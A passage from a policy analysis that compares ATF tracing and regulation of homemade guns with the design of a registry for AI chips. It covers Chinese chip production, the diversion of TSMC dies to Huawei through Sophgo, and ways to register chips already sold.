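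The count of homemade guns also includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. The law classes them as machine guns, although they cannot shoot by themselves. ATF counted 2,924 of them in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the number of homemade guns fell from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023, and the 2023 share was again 4.2 per cent. The fall is uncertain, because ATF's breakdown by type lists only 6,296 machine guns, parts and conversion devices for both years combined.

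It is also unclear whether the true share is higher or lower. ATF believes police recover many more homemade guns than they report. Weingarten thinks such guns are over-represented, because ATF has urged police to report them and some states have made possession a crime. Better reporting explains part of the rise. California supplied 55 per cent of the reports up to 2021 but only 39 per cent in 2022 and 2023, as other states began to report many more.

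Weingarten then estimates that Americans own 16 to 27 million homemade guns by applying the trace shares to a national stock of 500 million. This method does not work because police do not recover guns at random. Recovered guns tend to be recent purchases, while by his figures almost 300 million of the guns Americans own are more than 20 years old. ATF acknowledges in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* that it is hard to know how many homemade guns exist, since no one records them.

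Tracing of factory-made guns improved more than ATF's overall success rate shows, because more guns were homemade and had no records at all. The overall rate rose from 75 per cent in 2017 to 80 per cent in 2023. If nearly all traces of homemade guns fail, those guns made up about 2 per cent of failed traces in 2017 and 26 per cent in 2023, and the success rate for all other guns rose from 75 to 84 per cent.

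### The 2022 rule on kits

Many of the homemade pistols that police first encountered came from kits. A kit contained an almost finished frame and the gun's other parts, and the buyer drilled or filed the frame to complete it. Sellers argued that an unfinished frame was not yet a firearm, so they sold it without a serial number or a background check.

ATF's 2022 rule treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can "readily" turn it into a working gun, and it applies a similar test to unfinished frames and receivers. ATF judges this by eight factors, including the time, skill, equipment and money needed. Sellers of these kits and parts need a licence and must number them, record sales and run background checks on buyers. A licensed dealer who takes a homemade gun into stock must also number it, but the rule does not require hobbyists to number guns they build and keep. At least 17 states and the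 District of Columbia have their own laws on homemade guns.

The Supreme Court upheld ATF's rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. The challengers argued that the rule as a whole went beyond the 1968 Act, rather than contesting its use against a particular product, so the Court had to decide only whether the Act covers at least some kits and unfinished frames. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that it does, because the Act's definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, as the ABA Journal explains. Kits that need special tools or expertise may still fall outside the Act, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

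The decision left the constitutional questions open, and on 17 August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled against the government on them. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that he held the rule violates the Second Amendment and is too vague to give people fair notice. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels, the kind of law that persuaded the Seventh Circuit to uphold the ban on obliterated serial numbers. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, not to make homemade guns traceable, according to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

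His order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and it covers four products, so the rule still applies to most sellers. Four days later, the Ninth Circuit threw out a suit by California and the gun-control group Giffords, who thought the rule too weak. They objected that ATF treats an unfinished AR-15 receiver as a firearm only if the seller includes the tools or jigs to finish it, although a buyer can get those separately (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*). The court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them, and it did not decide whether ATF was right.

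ATF may also change the rule. It published 34 new and proposed rules in spring 2026, but as of May it had not finished reviewing the frame-or-receiver definitions, according to its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*.

Reports of homemade guns rose by 41 per cent in 2022 and by 1 per cent in 2023, the first full year of the rule. The timing is consistent with the rule working, but it is weak evidence because states were passing their own laws in the same years and people could still finish kits they had bought earlier. People can also avoid kits by using a 3D printer. *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means* (Schwaar, 2026) discusses New York's response, a law meant to make printers block gun parts.

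### AI chips already sold

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing power of the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the total would be close to 50 million by the end of 2026. A registry that began in January 2027 and covered only new chips would exclude all of that computing power.

Chips outside the system would be easier to record later than ghost guns, because they already have board numbers and factory IDs, and the newer ones have device keys. They lack only a shared record of who holds them. Nvidia knows the first buyer of most of its chips, so a government could build much of that record afterwards, which no one can do for a 3D-printed pistol.

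### Chips made in China

Chinese companies also design their own AI chips and have them made in China, mostly by the foundry SMIC. Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

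Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in one year, partly from silicon it already had in stock. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's rated speed, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equal 660,000 H100s. If Huawei met its target, one year's production of a single Chinese chip would add almost three-quarters as much computing power as those smuggled chips.

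An American registry could not include Chinese chips, because their makers have no reason to report to Washington. This hardly matters for export enforcement, since a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre breaks no US export rule on shipments to China. But a treaty limiting total computing power could not work unless China kept an equivalent record and let others check it.

### Dies bought through a front company

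In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a die made by Taiwan's TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025.

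Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. His figure came from unnamed government officials. A month later, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND put the number at nearly 3 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. A single false customer at a foundry may therefore have supplied more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled finished chips.

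TSMC made the dies in its own factories, tested them and presumably gave each one a factory ID, so its records could have been complete and still listed the wrong customer. The closest equivalent in gun crime is a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. Straw purchasers featured in 3,305 of the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, while unlicensed gunmaking featured in 253. False buyers also seem to be a much bigger source of trafficked chips than secret manufacture.

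A registry that began with the first sale of a finished chip would have missed the Sophgo dies, because Huawei packaged them itself. A registry that began at the foundry would have listed at least 2 million dies under Sophgo's name, and an inspector could then have asked Sophgo to show some of the finished chips. In January 2025, BIS instead told foundries to presume that an order for an advanced chip is for a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer placed it or a trusted packaging firm confirms that the chip is too small to qualify.

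### A basement and a chip factory

In November 2021, agents in Brown County, Wisconsin, searched the basement of a convicted felon suspected of trading homemade guns for methamphetamine. They found several 3D printers of a kind anyone can buy, memory cards with gun designs, printed frames and receivers, and conversion devices. They also found a working .22-calibre pistol made entirely of plastic, which did not set off an airport metal detector.

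No one can make an advanced AI chip at home, as people can with guns. In March 2025 TSMC said it planned to invest $165 billion in Arizona, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells and that the Netherlands does not let it ship to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses an older process with more steps and more waste. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which in 2025 came almost entirely from three companies in South Korea and the United States.

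Home gunmakers are numerous and mostly unknown, so ATF learns of their guns only when police find them. AI chips, by contrast, can be made in only a few factories, which are easy to identify. Analysts can estimate the factories' output from the machines, wafers and memory they buy, so inspectors could know roughly how many Huawei chips exist without a serial number on every one. But China's government supports the factories that make those chips, and American police can't search them as they can a home workshop in the United States. The United States can affect their production only by restricting their supplies or reaching an agreement with Beijing.

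### How fast does the old stock lose importance?

Guns from before 1968 fell from 11.6 per cent of trace requests in 2000 to 3.2 per cent in 2021, their share halving about every 11 years. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip enters the registry, older chips' share of that power will halve every seven months.

The table compares several cases, each starting at 100 per cent. For guns, that is their share of traces in 2000, and for chips it is all computing power on the day the registry opens.

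| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guns made before 1968 | 94% | 83% | 74% |
| Chips, if total power grows 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Chips, if total power doubles every year | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| Chips, if total power stays fixed and owners replace a fifth a year | 80% | 51% | 33% |

The unregistered share would stay above 0.3 per cent, because Chinese-made chips would keep adding to it. If Epoch AI's growth rate holds, Huawei's planned output for 2026 would be about 1.4 per cent of the computing power the world adds this year, and other Chinese companies make chips too.

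The old chips can also remain in use as their share of the total falls. An unregistered cluster of 100,000 H100s would be only 0.2 per cent of a world total of 50 million, but in 90 days it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, ten times as many as the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. The share is a fair measure of the problem for export enforcement, but the absolute number matters more for a limit on the largest training runs.

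The case of fixed computing power is the most worrying, because governments might create a registry precisely to limit AI development. If they restricted new chips, old ones would stay valuable and owners would keep them longer. Few would break down, judging by the low failure rate at the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but that reason would disappear if they couldn't buy newer ones. The price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled in China, which shows how scarcity can keep old chips in demand.

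### Registering chips that people already own

Governments could leave existing AI chips unregistered if they only wanted to stop future smuggling and expected the supply of chips to keep growing. To support a treaty, they would have to register those chips too, and the sooner they started, the fewer resales they would have to trace.

Regulators could start with the makers' records of serial numbers and first buyers, then require each buyer to confirm which chips it still has and name the recipients of any it has sold. Newer chips could confirm their identity by attestation, but inspectors would have to identify older ones by their printed numbers, perhaps along with a timing fingerprint taken at registration. Inspectors would also need to visit a random sample of sites, because an owner could claim to still have chips it had sold to a smuggler.

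Owners of smuggled chips would have the most to lose by coming forward. Owners of illegal guns had the same problem. In 1968, the Supreme Court held in *Haynes v. United States* that the government could not punish someone for failing to register an illegal weapon, because registering would have meant confessing to a crime. Later that year, Congress limited how prosecutors could use registration records and gave owners of unregistered machine guns and similar weapons 30 days to register them without penalty. American companies have no right against self-incrimination, so a chip law would not need the same protection for them. A short amnesty might still bring in resellers who broke the rules by accident. It would do little about chips in China, because their owners have no reason to trust an American promise.

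The 2022 gun rule offers a more gradual method. A dealer must number a homemade gun when it comes into stock, so some guns enter the records years after they were made. Chip repairers and licensed resellers could similarly have to register any unlisted chip they handle, and Nvidia could make registration a condition of warranty service and new orders. This would reach most companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier. A government could not rely on this method for a complete count by a fixed date, because an owner who never sold a chip or sent it for repair would never have to register it.
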